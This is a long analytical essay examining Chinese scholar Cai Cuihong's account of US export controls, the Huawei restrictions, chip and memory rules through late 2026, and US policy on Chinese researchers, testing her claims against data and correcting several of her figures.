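# Cai Cuihong on US technology controls, decoupling and technology nationalism toward China

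## Who Cai Cuihong is and how she explains US policy

Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) is a professor of international relations at Fudan University's Center for American Studies in Shanghai and deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. She studies the role of technology in US-China relations. Since 2019 she has argued that the US government restricts Chinese access to technology mainly to preserve American dominance, and that the restrictions are likely to erode it.

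Cai's work often refers to export controls, the Entity List and decoupling. An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may send specified items to without such a licence; the Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been on it since 2019. Decoupling means deliberately reducing the links in trade, investment, research and technology between the US and China. Export controls need not amount to decoupling, because a government can restrict a few items and leave most trade alone, but much of the dispute about US policy is over whether its controls do amount to decoupling.

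Cai Cuihong took two degrees in biophysics before her doctorate in international relations in 2002, according to her Fudan University staff profile, *CAI Cuihong* (2022). Her first book, on the internet and international politics, came out in 2003. Her later books cover US information security strategy, US-China cyber politics and, in 2026, data governance.

Cai publishes long papers in Chinese academic journals and short English pieces in the state-run newspaper China Daily. The Chinese version of her Fudan University profile, *蔡翠红* (2022), also lists a 2025 article in People's Daily and a 2026 article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's flagship journal. Qiushi's main readers are officials and policy specialists inside China, according to *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on Chinese official media. The National Social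 Science Fund, a state body, supported her main 2025 paper on US technology policy as part of a project on digital sovereignty and national security. Where she publishes and who funds her help to explain why she tends to end her papers with advice to the Chinese government and interprets Chinese aims more generously than American ones, though they don't settle whether she is right about the United States.

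### A strategy that undermines itself

Cai (2019) published *Technological Hegemony and the Paradox of "Superpower"* in July 2019, two months after the United States added Huawei to the Entity List. She defines "technological hegemony" as a state's use of technological superiority, and of barriers against rivals, to keep its dominant position. In the abstract, she calls it a consistent American strategy that many parts of the government pursue together, a claim that runs through her later work. The means she lists are trade protection and technical barriers, economic sanctions and court action, limits on exchange and on the supply of technology, and pressure on other states to join technology alliances.

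Cai argues that these policies weaken the power they are meant to preserve. She names four harms to the United States: lost competitiveness, distorted supply chains, reduced soft power (the ability to attract other countries rather than push them) and weaker alliances. Her premise is that technology works through openness. A plausible account of each harm follows from that premise. American firms lose customers and the revenue that pays for research. Suppliers rearrange production around legal risk instead of cost. Foreigners stop thinking of the United States as an open country, and allies resent bearing the losses from restrictions they did not choose.

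These losses are plausible, but hegemony depends on how a country compares with others. If the controls cost American chip firms a tenth of their sales and set Chinese chipmakers back five years, the United States would be poorer but further ahead. A list of American losses is therefore not enough to establish the paradox. Cai also has to show that the United States loses more than China does, or that other countries gain at American expense.

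### Why the rivalry became a "tech war"

Cai and Wang (2025) supplied the causal theory in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (the journal's English title is "Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China"). Wang Biye was then a master's student at Fudan. Cai and Wang use 战争化, literally "war-ization", to describe US policy that applies the logic of military coercion to technology. They observe that many Chinese scholars had written about a tech war, but few had used theories of war to analyse one.

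Cai and Wang find the root cause in a shift of power between the two countries. A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in *The War Ledger* (1980) that a major war is most likely when a rising state has nearly caught up with the dominant one and resents its place in the existing order. In their account, the rising state attacks. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), described preventive war, in which a dominant state sees its lead shrinking and attacks while it still can. Cai and Wang cite both books, but Gilpin's preventive war fits their argument better because they hold that the United States started the tech war. They accept Organski and Kugler's condition that the two states are nearly equal in strength, but not that the rising state is resentful. China, they write, wants more say in a fairer international order, and American officials with a hegemonic outlook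 mistake this for a revisionist bid for power. That is a large claim to make without argument, since Organski and Kugler's theory depends on whether the rising state is dissatisfied.

The claim that the gap is closing rests mainly on two statistics. China's GDP rose from 40.47% of the US level in 2010 to 64.18% in 2023. Over the same years, its annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to 1,677,000, while US applications rose from 490,000 to 598,000.

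The GDP and patent figures are weak evidence that China was catching up in the technologies that worried US officials, though it may still have been doing so. The ratio of China's GDP to that of the US, in current dollars, peaked at about three-quarters in 2021 and then fell, so China was losing ground on this measure when the Biden administration brought in its chip controls in October 2022. If American fear tracked GDP, it should have eased a little by then. Patent application counts measure the number of filings, not their value. In a later paper that she wrote alone, *超越“修昔底德陷阱”* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'"), Cai grants that American AI patents receive far more citations on average than Chinese ones.

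The direct cause, for Cai and Wang, is the spread of new technology, which speeds up the shift of power and changes what power consists of. They describe three forms:

- Productive power is economic. China has climbed from one-sided dependence on American technology to a position in which each country needs the other's part of the supply chain, and the US government has responded by drawing factories home or towards allies.
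- Coercive power is military. Chinese advances in hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and battlefield software challenge an American advantage of long standing.
- Normative power is the ability to write technical standards and rules, from which the authors of a standard gain early access to markets and income from patents.

Cai and Wang also invoke the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of those who already have much to gain more. Advanced AI needs money, data and computing power, so countries that have these pull away from the rest. This explains why the United States and China might both leave other countries behind, but not why China should gain on the United States. By itself, the effect would favour whichever of the two began ahead.

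### The two halves of the strategy

On the defensive side, Cai and Wang say, US governments build up American technology through policy, talent and funding. Policy includes national plans and laws such as the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018. Talent includes science education and easier immigration for specialists. In this paper and in *Leading the tech revolution* (2025), their short version for China Daily, they describe naturalisation as a way to erode other countries' advantage in talent. Funding includes research budgets, subsidies and tax relief, such as $4 billion in credits for clean-energy supply chains.

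Most rich countries do these things, and American politicians had domestic reasons for doing them, including jobs and climate policy. Cai and Wang acknowledge the economic aims but write that the funding is essentially still a defensive move in a tech war. The measures do little to support that reading, because they would probably look the same if it were wrong.

They use military theory to explain the offensive side. They start from six strategies of war, set aside decapitation (striking the enemy's leaders) and intimidation as rare in technology competition, and apply the other four to US policy.

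| Tactic | What it means in war, for Cai and Wang | US measures they place under it |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Steadily draining the opponent's resources | Screening of Chinese investment, limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, visa limits, prosecutions of researchers |
| Punishment | Inflicting pain on important targets to weaken the will to fight | Closing the US telecoms market to Chinese operators and equipment makers |
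| Denial | Directly reducing the opponent's fighting power | Export controls, the Entity List and related blacklists |
| Risk | Creating a situation that could escalate out of control, to force a compromise | Technology alliances with other states |

For these categories they cite Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* and Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. Pape sorted air campaigns into punishment, risk, denial and decapitation, so they have added attrition to his list. The more important difference is the tactics' purpose. Pape and Schelling wrote about coercion, which means getting an opponent to change its mind. The coercer makes a demand, and the pain stops, or never starts, if the opponent gives way. Schelling contrasted this with brute force, where one side takes or destroys what it wants without needing the other's consent.

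Most of the chip controls look more like brute force in that sense. If they work, they do so by keeping equipment out of Chinese hands, and no obvious concession would lead the US government to lift them. They can fairly be called "denial" in ordinary English, but Pape uses the term for convincing an enemy that fighting on is useless so that it settles. Cai and Wang identify no settlement that US officials want.

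The term "punishment" is also a loose fit. Pape meant making civilians suffer, which is supposed to turn the population or its government against the war. Cai and Wang mean that Chinese firms without customers will drop out of the competition. A firm that drops out for lack of revenue has lost capacity more than will, which is closer to attrition by Cai and Wang's own definitions.

"Risk" is the concept that fits least well. Schelling argued that two sides close to a disaster that neither fully controls can use the shared danger to bargain, each hoping the other will back away first. Cai and Wang's definition, an uncontrollable situation that may escalate, is faithful to this, but their examples are not. They list working groups among the United States, Japan, India and Australia, the AUKUS pact with Britain and Australia, and partnerships on chips and minerals. They say these arrangements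 aim to isolate China, which depends on adding participants rather than on events getting out of hand. An alliance of suppliers is better described as a way to make denial complete, since a ban on American machines achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese firm sells the same thing. A closer match to Schelling would be the exchange of chip controls and Chinese limits on mineral exports, in which each government's reply might set off a shortage that neither wanted.

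So the military vocabulary helps classify a great many measures but explains them less well. Pape's main finding was that punishment seldom wins concessions and that denial sometimes does. Cai and Wang could have used this as a prediction to test, but they don't compare how effective the four tactics are.

### What US officials said they were doing

The best American evidence for Cai's account of motive comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In a September 2022 speech reported by Fortune (2022), he said that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" over rivals. He abandoned the older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The Commerce Department issued sweeping controls on those chips the next month.

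Sullivan was describing America's position relative to China, and he named no particular weapon that the lead was supposed to keep out of Chinese hands. Cai and Wang also point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress similarly tied national security to American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. If security means leadership, the same policy can be described as both protecting American security and preserving American primacy.

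Officials also gave narrower reasons. When the Commerce Department announced the October 2022 rules, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. Cai and these officials disagree about whether the US technological lead is an end in itself or a means to military safety. Officials' stated reasons can't settle this, because an official would say much the same things in either case.

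The scope of the controls is better evidence. A government concerned with military use should leave ordinary commerce alone, while one concerned with primacy should target Chinese commercial success wherever it appears. Harithas and Schumacher (2025), in *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, a Chinese abridgement of their study for the Washington think tank CSIS, give some support to each reading. They write that the 2022 rules followed the principle of "small yard, high fence", which meant very strict controls on a few critical technologies, and that American firms could still sell less advanced chips and machines to China. But they also write that the rules were meant to choke off China's AI ambitions and weaken its AI capabilities for the long term, which is a broader aim than keeping chips out of missiles.

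In *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"*, Cai quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. Its members warned that full decoupling could deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, markets and capital, and they recommended targeted decoupling in critical fields instead. Their plan was still meant to keep the United States ahead, but it had limits, and the 2025 account of an all-round war strategy gives little space to such limits.

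The same paper softens her theory in other ways. Cai now argues that AI both worsens and eases the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. She attributes the chip controls to anxiety that the period of American advantage is ending fast. But shared supply chains, shared risks and international research communities hold the two countries together in what she calls "symbiotic rivalry". She also describes a security dilemma, in which each state takes precautions that the other sees as a grab for advantage. When US officials tighten controls, China speeds up its own development, and American anxiety grows. This spiral can happen even if neither side seeks hegemony. She doesn't say how much of her earlier explanation she would give up in favor of this one.

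### One motive or many

By August 2026, Cai was describing US policy as the work of officials with different aims. In her account, given in an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies plan for unlikely but very damaging outcomes, so they lean towards restricting a technology early even when it has great commercial value. Treasury officials ask whether American capital is helping China develop sensitive technology, and whether they can target financial sanctions precisely enough to spare ordinary business. The State Department has to find out whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea will follow the United States, and whether Washington can offer other countries an attractive alternative. The Commerce Department must weigh the risk of a stronger Chinese military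 against the risk that excessive controls will make American firms lose markets and speed up the development of Chinese substitutes.

She divides the companies by business model. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, fears losing revenue and influence over standards, and wants controls on only the most advanced products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supports strict chip controls and puts the American lead in advanced AI ahead of short-term sales. Meta favours open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese ones. Cai adds that the boundaries between the camps are not fixed, and that the Treasury is not always moderate and the Defense Department is not always hawkish.

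The 2019 article portrayed American strategists as blindly bringing harms like lost markets, faster Chinese substitution and reluctant allies on themselves. In the interview, Cai says Commerce and State Department officials already weigh these harms and Nvidia argues about them in public. If she is right, the US government is making a trade-off with some knowledge of the harms. It may still get the trade-off wrong, but that would be a different kind of failure from not seeing its own interests.

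Cai still sees a common purpose beneath the disagreements. She finds a "very stable consensus" that China is the most important state competitor of the United States in AI, so Americans argue over how to compete, within what limits, and with what sacrifices. This position is narrower than the 2025 claim and much easier to defend. A general can accept it because of Chinese weapons, a chip executive because of Chinese chips, and a senator because of voters, without any of them having American hegemony in mind.

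## Huawei, chip controls and the expanding "small yard"

In her August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai divides US technology policy since 2017 into three stages. In Donald Trump's first term, officials restricted particular firms and transactions. Under Joe Biden, they tried to control the whole process by which China produces frontier AI, from chip design to model training. In Trump's second term, she says, the contest has widened to the global AI ecosystem. In her view, officials moved from asking who might obtain a technology in the first stage to asking what limits Chinese capability in the second.

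### Huawei under punishment and denial

Huawei, which makes network equipment, phones and AI chips, is the main case from the first stage. In Cai and Wang's terms, it faced both punishment (closed markets) and denial (withheld technology).

Congress was behind most of the measures punishing Huawei. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 stopped federal agencies from using Huawei equipment. Under a second law, signed in March 2020, the Federal Communications Commission barred American carriers from spending federal subsidies on it, and the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 ended new licences for it altogether. Cai and Wang add that US diplomats campaigned against Huawei abroad, and that under this pressure the European Commission dropped the company from its internal networks in 2023.

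The United States began denying Huawei technology in May 2019, when it put the company on the Entity List. Officials can still license sales to a listed company, and Intel and Qualcomm held licences to sell Huawei some chips until May 2024. The Commerce Department revoked those licences after Huawei launched a laptop with AI features and an Intel processor.

A 2020 rule probably hurt Huawei more. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC relied on American equipment. It did this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The measure blurs Cai's distinction between the first two stages because it targeted one company by controlling the manufacturing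 process, and the Biden administration later used the same rule against China as a whole.

Cai and Wang measure the damage by Huawei's revenue in the Americas, which they say fell from 52.478 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.362 billion in 2023, or from 9.6% of the total to 5%. The revenue figures and the 5% agree with Huawei's own accounts. The 9.6% appears to be a mistake, because Huawei's 2019 results, which UNB carried, give it as the Americas' growth over the previous year. DIGITIMES gives Huawei's total 2019 sales as 858.833 billion yuan, which makes the Americas' share 6.1%. So the share fell by about one percentage point rather than nearly halving.

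Huawei's revenue in the Americas rose in 2019 even though, as KrASIA reported, the company had ceased operations in the United States after the listing. Much of that revenue must have come from Canada and Latin America, so the growth rate is a poor measure of what Huawei lost when the US market closed. Revenue in the Americas then fell by 24.5% in 2020, according to Converge Digest.

Huawei's revenue fell in every region, most steeply in Asia Pacific:

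| Huawei revenue, billion yuan | 2019 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 506.7 | 471.3 | −7% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 206.0 | 145.3 | −29% |
| Asia Pacific | 70.5 | 41.0 | −42% |
| Americas | 52.5 | 35.4 | −33% |
| Total, including other revenue | 858.8 | 704.2 | −18% |

This looks more like the effect of denial than of punishment. Hardly any of these sales depended on American customers, but Huawei's phones depended on TSMC's chips everywhere and on Google's apps outside China. Huawei shipped more than 240 million smartphones in 2019, according to its *2019 Annual Report*. Cai and Wang note that it later fell from second place in the world phone market to outside the top five. Some of the lost revenue had come from Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold in late 2020, but it sold the brand because of the supply restrictions.

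Huawei has since recovered, mainly at home, so if the punishment was meant to make the company give up, it failed. Revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then began to climb. In 2023 Huawei surprised US officials by releasing the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By 2024 it was the second-largest phone brand in China, just ahead of Apple, and Fortune (2025) put its annual revenue at $118 billion, close to the 2020 peak. Cai and Wang are right that the company has turned inward, as the share of its revenue from outside China fell from 41% to 33% between 2019 and 2023.

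US controls had a more lasting effect on Huawei's AI chips. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, the former Biden official Chris McGuire says that Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, and that TSMC manufactured it. After losing access to TSMC, he says, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse.

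### From one company to a whole production process

The October 2022 rules applied this approach to China as a whole. They required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or machines useful only for making advanced chips. For the much longer list of machines that can make both old and new kinds of chip, the rules depended on the customer. An American firm could not knowingly supply them to a Chinese factory that was producing advanced chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the chip thresholds because Nvidia had designed processors that fell just below them.

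The next large addition, in December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory. This memory sits beside an AI processor and supplies data quickly. With slower memory, the processor spends much of its time waiting. CSIS cites an estimate that high-bandwidth memory accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The two Korean firms use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule applies to them too. Chinese buyers may still purchase an older generation of this memory if they do not use it for AI.

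The same package covered more manufacturing equipment, including some chosen to make "multipatterning" harder. This technique uses several passes of an older lithography machine to draw finer features than one pass could. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relies on it because it cannot buy the newest machines. The Commerce Department also controlled several kinds of software for developing and producing chips, added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS observes that this last rule could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world, although the department exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

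Cai objects that the Biden administration kept expanding the controls it called a "small yard, high fence." She says the yard stopped being small as officials added chips, then equipment, software and memory.

CSIS explains the same additions differently and considers them broadly consistent with the reasons for the 2022 rules. Refusing to sell China chips achieves little if it can buy the machines to make them, and restricting processors achieves little if Huawei can buy the memory that makes its own processors useful. On this view, chips, tools and memory form a single chokepoint, the "small yard" has only ever contained the capacity for large-scale AI computing, and the later rules closed loopholes.

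This argument is convincing for memory chips, but it is weaker as a general defence because it has no natural stopping point. Every component of every machine has a supplier, so officials can always find another gap to close. The argument also can't explain changes in the controls' purpose.

Paul Triolo gives an example of such a change in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 thresholds. The original rules were aimed at chips for training frontier models, but the H20 turned out to be very good at inference (running a model after training), and in April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip. Controlling chips for inference was a new objective. Triolo also points out that the 2022 rules counted 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as "advanced" when leading manufacturers had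 already reached 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips). He is a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, so his clients may have an interest in looser rules, but both facts are easy to check.

The "small yard" grew by more than the chokepoint argument can explain. This doesn't show that officials wanted hegemony, because an official who cared only about Chinese military AI would also have worried about memory, and might well have worried about inference.

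### The controls in late 2026

Cai and Wang opened their 2025 paper with the AI Diffusion Rule as evidence that US jurisdiction was spreading. The Biden administration issued this rule in January 2025, in its last days, to set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

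The rule that rescinded it also added new controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the older controls on physical shipments did not prevent. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which supports Cai's remark three months earlier that the Treasury is not always moderate.

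Policy on the chips themselves, by contrast, has loosened. After restricting the H20, the administration licensed it again in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports of the more powerful H200 to China case by case. Cai describes Trump's second-term policy as more transactional than Biden's, and the H200 terms support her description because the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

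Another condition, set out in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. This fits Cai's theory rather well, because a cap tied to American purchases preserves a lead, while a government that feared a specific military use would more naturally cap the total amount. The cap may also have been meant to protect American customers from shortages, as other conditions do.

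China then limited the trade too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips arrived in August 2026 under Chinese import licences, but that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, without explaining why.

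The remaining dispute concerns the reach of the Entity List. Chinese firms have evaded it by buying through shell companies. An executive at an equipment maker complained, in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, that some customers changed their names from one quarter to the next. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule would have restricted a great many companies that no official had examined, though it can also be seen as closing a loophole, like the memory controls. BIS suspended it that November as part of a trade truce, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspension of measures against American companies on its equivalent list for two months from 10 November,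 according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

### What the controls cost each side

Cai and Wang predict that the restrictions will weaken American technology companies in world markets and push China to replace American products faster. The evidence for these two predictions differs.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* supplies the most detailed estimates of the cost to American firms. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, used data from the American chip industry's trade association. Its 2025 model removes 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the $77 billion in chip sales that American firms made in China in 2024, and assumes that research spending and jobs shrink in proportion. If all those sales disappeared, American firms would cut their $56 billion in research spending by about $14 billion in the first year,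 and after five years their share of the world market would be 38% instead of 48%. In the mildest case, which represents Entity List restrictions, they would lose about $8 billion in sales and cut research spending by $1 billion.

ITIF presents these as hypothetical scenarios and says the actual controls are limited. The mildest case is therefore a better guide to recent policy than the dramatic one. Even the mildest case may overstate the loss for AI chips, because the model leaves out replacement sales to other buyers. When AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of them elsewhere. Makers of chipmaking equipment may find it harder to replace Chinese customers, and Triolo cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs to American suppliers.

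The model can't test the claim about Chinese substitution because it distributes the lost American sales among other countries according to their existing market shares. That assumption gives Chinese firms only 12% of the lost sales and South Korean firms more than twice as much. If controls cause Chinese firms to improve faster, the model's results won't reflect it.

Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how closely the two countries' technologies are linked by counting how often Chinese and American patents cited each other between 2000 and 2021. They combined this measure with the accounts of publicly traded companies. To estimate the effect of the Entity List, they compared changes in affected firms with changes in similar, unaffected firms over the same period.

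Chinese firms in more decoupled sectors took out more patents but became less profitable and less productive. American firms showed little effect, which fits poorly with Cai's first claim. The Entity List results fit her second claim better. Sanctioned firms and those downstream of them, which build on their technology, lost profits and innovated less. But firms upstream, whose technology the sanctioned sectors draw on, became more productive and did more original research, as one would expect in the early stages of substitution. These findings are limited because the data end before the October 2022 controls and because Huawei, the most important sanctioned firm, is not a listed company.

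More upstream innovation does not necessarily lead to many more chips, and estimates suggest that Chinese output is low. McGuire cited a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, and considered a news report implying 300,000 broadly consistent with it. Nvidia was making about 5 million, each perhaps five or six times as powerful. These figures give Nvidia roughly 80 to 150 times Huawei's total computing power, though McGuire allowed that the gap might be only tenfold. Based on the companies' published plans, he expected it to widen through 2027. McGuire helped make US technology policy, so he has a reason to think it worked, and Huawei may have raised output since. Still, Huawei would have to produce many times what he estimated to approach Nvidia's total computing power.

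A 2026 Asia Society essay disputing Triolo's position explains why chip output is hard to raise. SMIC's most advanced process reportedly costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. China also lacks enough high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. The essay adds that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so US controls can't have created the ambition. The controls may have made it more urgent, and they certainly left Chinese companies with fewer suppliers to choose from.

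Cai accepts most of this. In the interview she names advanced manufacturing, memory and packaging as China's most obvious weaknesses, and says that outside pressure will not automatically produce a breakthrough. She expects higher costs first, substitution in the medium term and possibly a different technological ecosystem in the long term. She warns that the pressure could entrench the gap if China merely duplicates effort or settles for inferior replacements. This position is more careful than the 2025 paper's. It allows for a period in which Huawei wins a larger share of the Chinese market while China as a whole has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

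The chips in Hong Kong suggest that the Chinese government is willing to make sacrifices for such a period. According to a news report cited by McGuire, Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2026. About as many H200s were waiting for permission to cross the border, and each was at least as powerful as Huawei's best chip at the time of that report.

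## Researchers, standards and alliances: the effects on global technology governance

Cai and Wang's theory of a tech war also covers researchers, technical standards and alliances. They class the limits on researchers as attrition and the technology alliances as risk. Their broadest claim about harm is that American policy damages science and shared rule-making for everyone, including countries with no part in the rivalry.

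### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Its goals, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, included a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories and universities whom China might use to obtain technology. Cai and Wang call the programme malicious accusation and write that it drew in more than 162 "entities" and led to 45 convictions.

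Both numbers come from a database compiled by the magazine MIT Technology Review, which counts companies as well as people. On these figures, prosecutors convicted about 28% of those they charged, far below the usual rate in federal courts. But many of the accused were in China, where no American court could try them, so the low rate doesn't show that the charges were false.

Chinese intelligence used academic exchange at least once in the way the Justice Department feared. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. According to ASEE Prism (2022), a magazine for engineering educators, court documents show that Xu exchanged information with a Nanjing university and invited a GE employee to speak there.

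The American Institute of Physics reports that a jury acquitted the mathematician Mingqing Xiao of lying to a federal science agency about a link to a Chinese university, but convicted him of failing to report a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. Prosecutors sought a year in prison, but he received a year's probation and a $600 fine.

The FBI defended the programme by citing the scale of the threat. Its director told Congress in April 2021 that it had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases tied to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). But an open case is only a suspicion, and the 2,000 investigations far outnumber the 45 convictions. The Justice Department dropped the programme's name in 2022 and said it would change its policy on prosecutions, though some cases continued.

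Cai and Wang leave out the real espionage, and their term "malicious" is stronger than the record supports. Even without malice, prosecutors under pressure to find spies on campus would have brought much the same cases under a badly designed programme.

### Recruiting some and excluding others

Cai and Wang think the US government was sorting Chinese talent rather than simply shutting it out. In their account, the first Trump administration put science students on one-year visas and barred people connected with "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces. The Biden administration kept these limits and lifted others. This let it absorb skilled Chinese immigrants while turning away students and visiting researchers who would have taken their training home.

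Some Chinese graduates do stay in the United States. In 2023 about 29,000 were on the work extension for science and engineering graduates, according to the *2023 SEVIS by the Numbers Report* from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. (SEVIS is its database of foreign students.) The evidence that the US deliberately set out to capture Chinese talent is weaker. Cai and Wang say the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 made it easier for foreign science students to stay, but Congress never passed that bill. A government with that aim would presumably have started by lifting the legal cap on green cards for people born in any one country, which makes Chinese applicants wait longer than most.

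The exclusions were also narrow, at least formally. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked just over 1,000 visas under the military-civil fusion order. That number is far smaller than the fall in student numbers that Cai and Wang report, from 474,000 in 2019 to 324,000 in 2022.

Those two figures are right. ICE's *2019 All Countries of Citizenship by Number of Active SEVIS Records* gives 474,497 for China, and The PIE News, which covers international education, gives 324,196 for 2022. They include schoolchildren, about 35,000 of them in 2019, so they are a rough guide to scientific training. The bigger difficulty is the pandemic, which Cai and Wang do not separate from American policy. Comparing China with other countries helps:

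| Foreign students in the US | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | Change, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 474,497 | 382,561 | 324,196 | −32% |
| India | 249,221 | 207,460 | 297,151 | +19% |
| All countries except China | 1,049,261 | 869,008 | 1,037,961 | −1% |

About three-fifths of the Chinese decline came in 2020, when numbers from the rest of the world fell almost as steeply (17%, against 19% for China). The pandemic is the obvious explanation for that part. Other countries' numbers had nearly recovered by 2022, while China's kept falling. American policy may have contributed to this, but so may China's own border restrictions, which lasted until January 2023, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

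Cai and Wang also cite OECD figures on where scientists move, but they made a serious error. They write that the United States had a net inflow of 4.437 million researchers in 2018, which is more than twice its research workforce. They give China's gain as 1.576 million in 2018 and 2.408 million in 2021. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, reports the OECD's 2021 figure for China as 2,408 people. The paper's 2021 figure for China is therefore a thousand times too large, and its 2018 figures almost certainly contain the same mistake. The paper gives the American net loss in 2021 as 4,150 people, which is on a different scale from the other figures, so dividing by a thousand won't correct it.

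The correction doesn't change the direction of the trend. Cato confirms that the United States went from a net gain of 4,292 scientific authors in 2017 to a net loss in 2021. But China's net gain was only 116 in 2017, so if the corrected 2018 figure is about 1,576, most of its improvement came before the China Initiative could have had much effect. The OECD attributes the reversal to more Chinese scientists returning home, and some had evidently already begun to return.

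The most direct evidence on researchers comes from a study summarised by SCCEI, Stanford's centre on China's economy. It used a database of more than 200 million publications to track US-based scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers. After 2018, departures rose by 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The researchers also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. Some 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and nearly half of those who had held federal grants meant to avoid applying for more. Worried people are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and departures had been rising since 2010. Still, fear of prosecution would explain avoiding federal grants much more readily than better job offers in China would.

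The Chinese government has also been recruiting scientists since 2006, through programmes including the Thousand Talents Program of 2008, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. More recently, Yisu Zhou of Duke Kunshan University told Times Higher Education that Trump's second-term science policy had accelerated the exodus, and contrasted China's stable funding with America's. Unstable funding hurts American science generally, so it is poor evidence of a strategy aimed at China.

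The potential losses are large on both sides. Xie and Freeman (2023), in *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, estimate that in 2018 China-born researchers working in the United States contributed to 27% of papers with a US address, and researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38% of papers with a Chinese address. Sending experienced scientists back to China was therefore unlikely to drain it of talent. This evidence fits Cai's older argument, that restrictions undermine the power they are meant to protect, better than it fits the theory of attrition.

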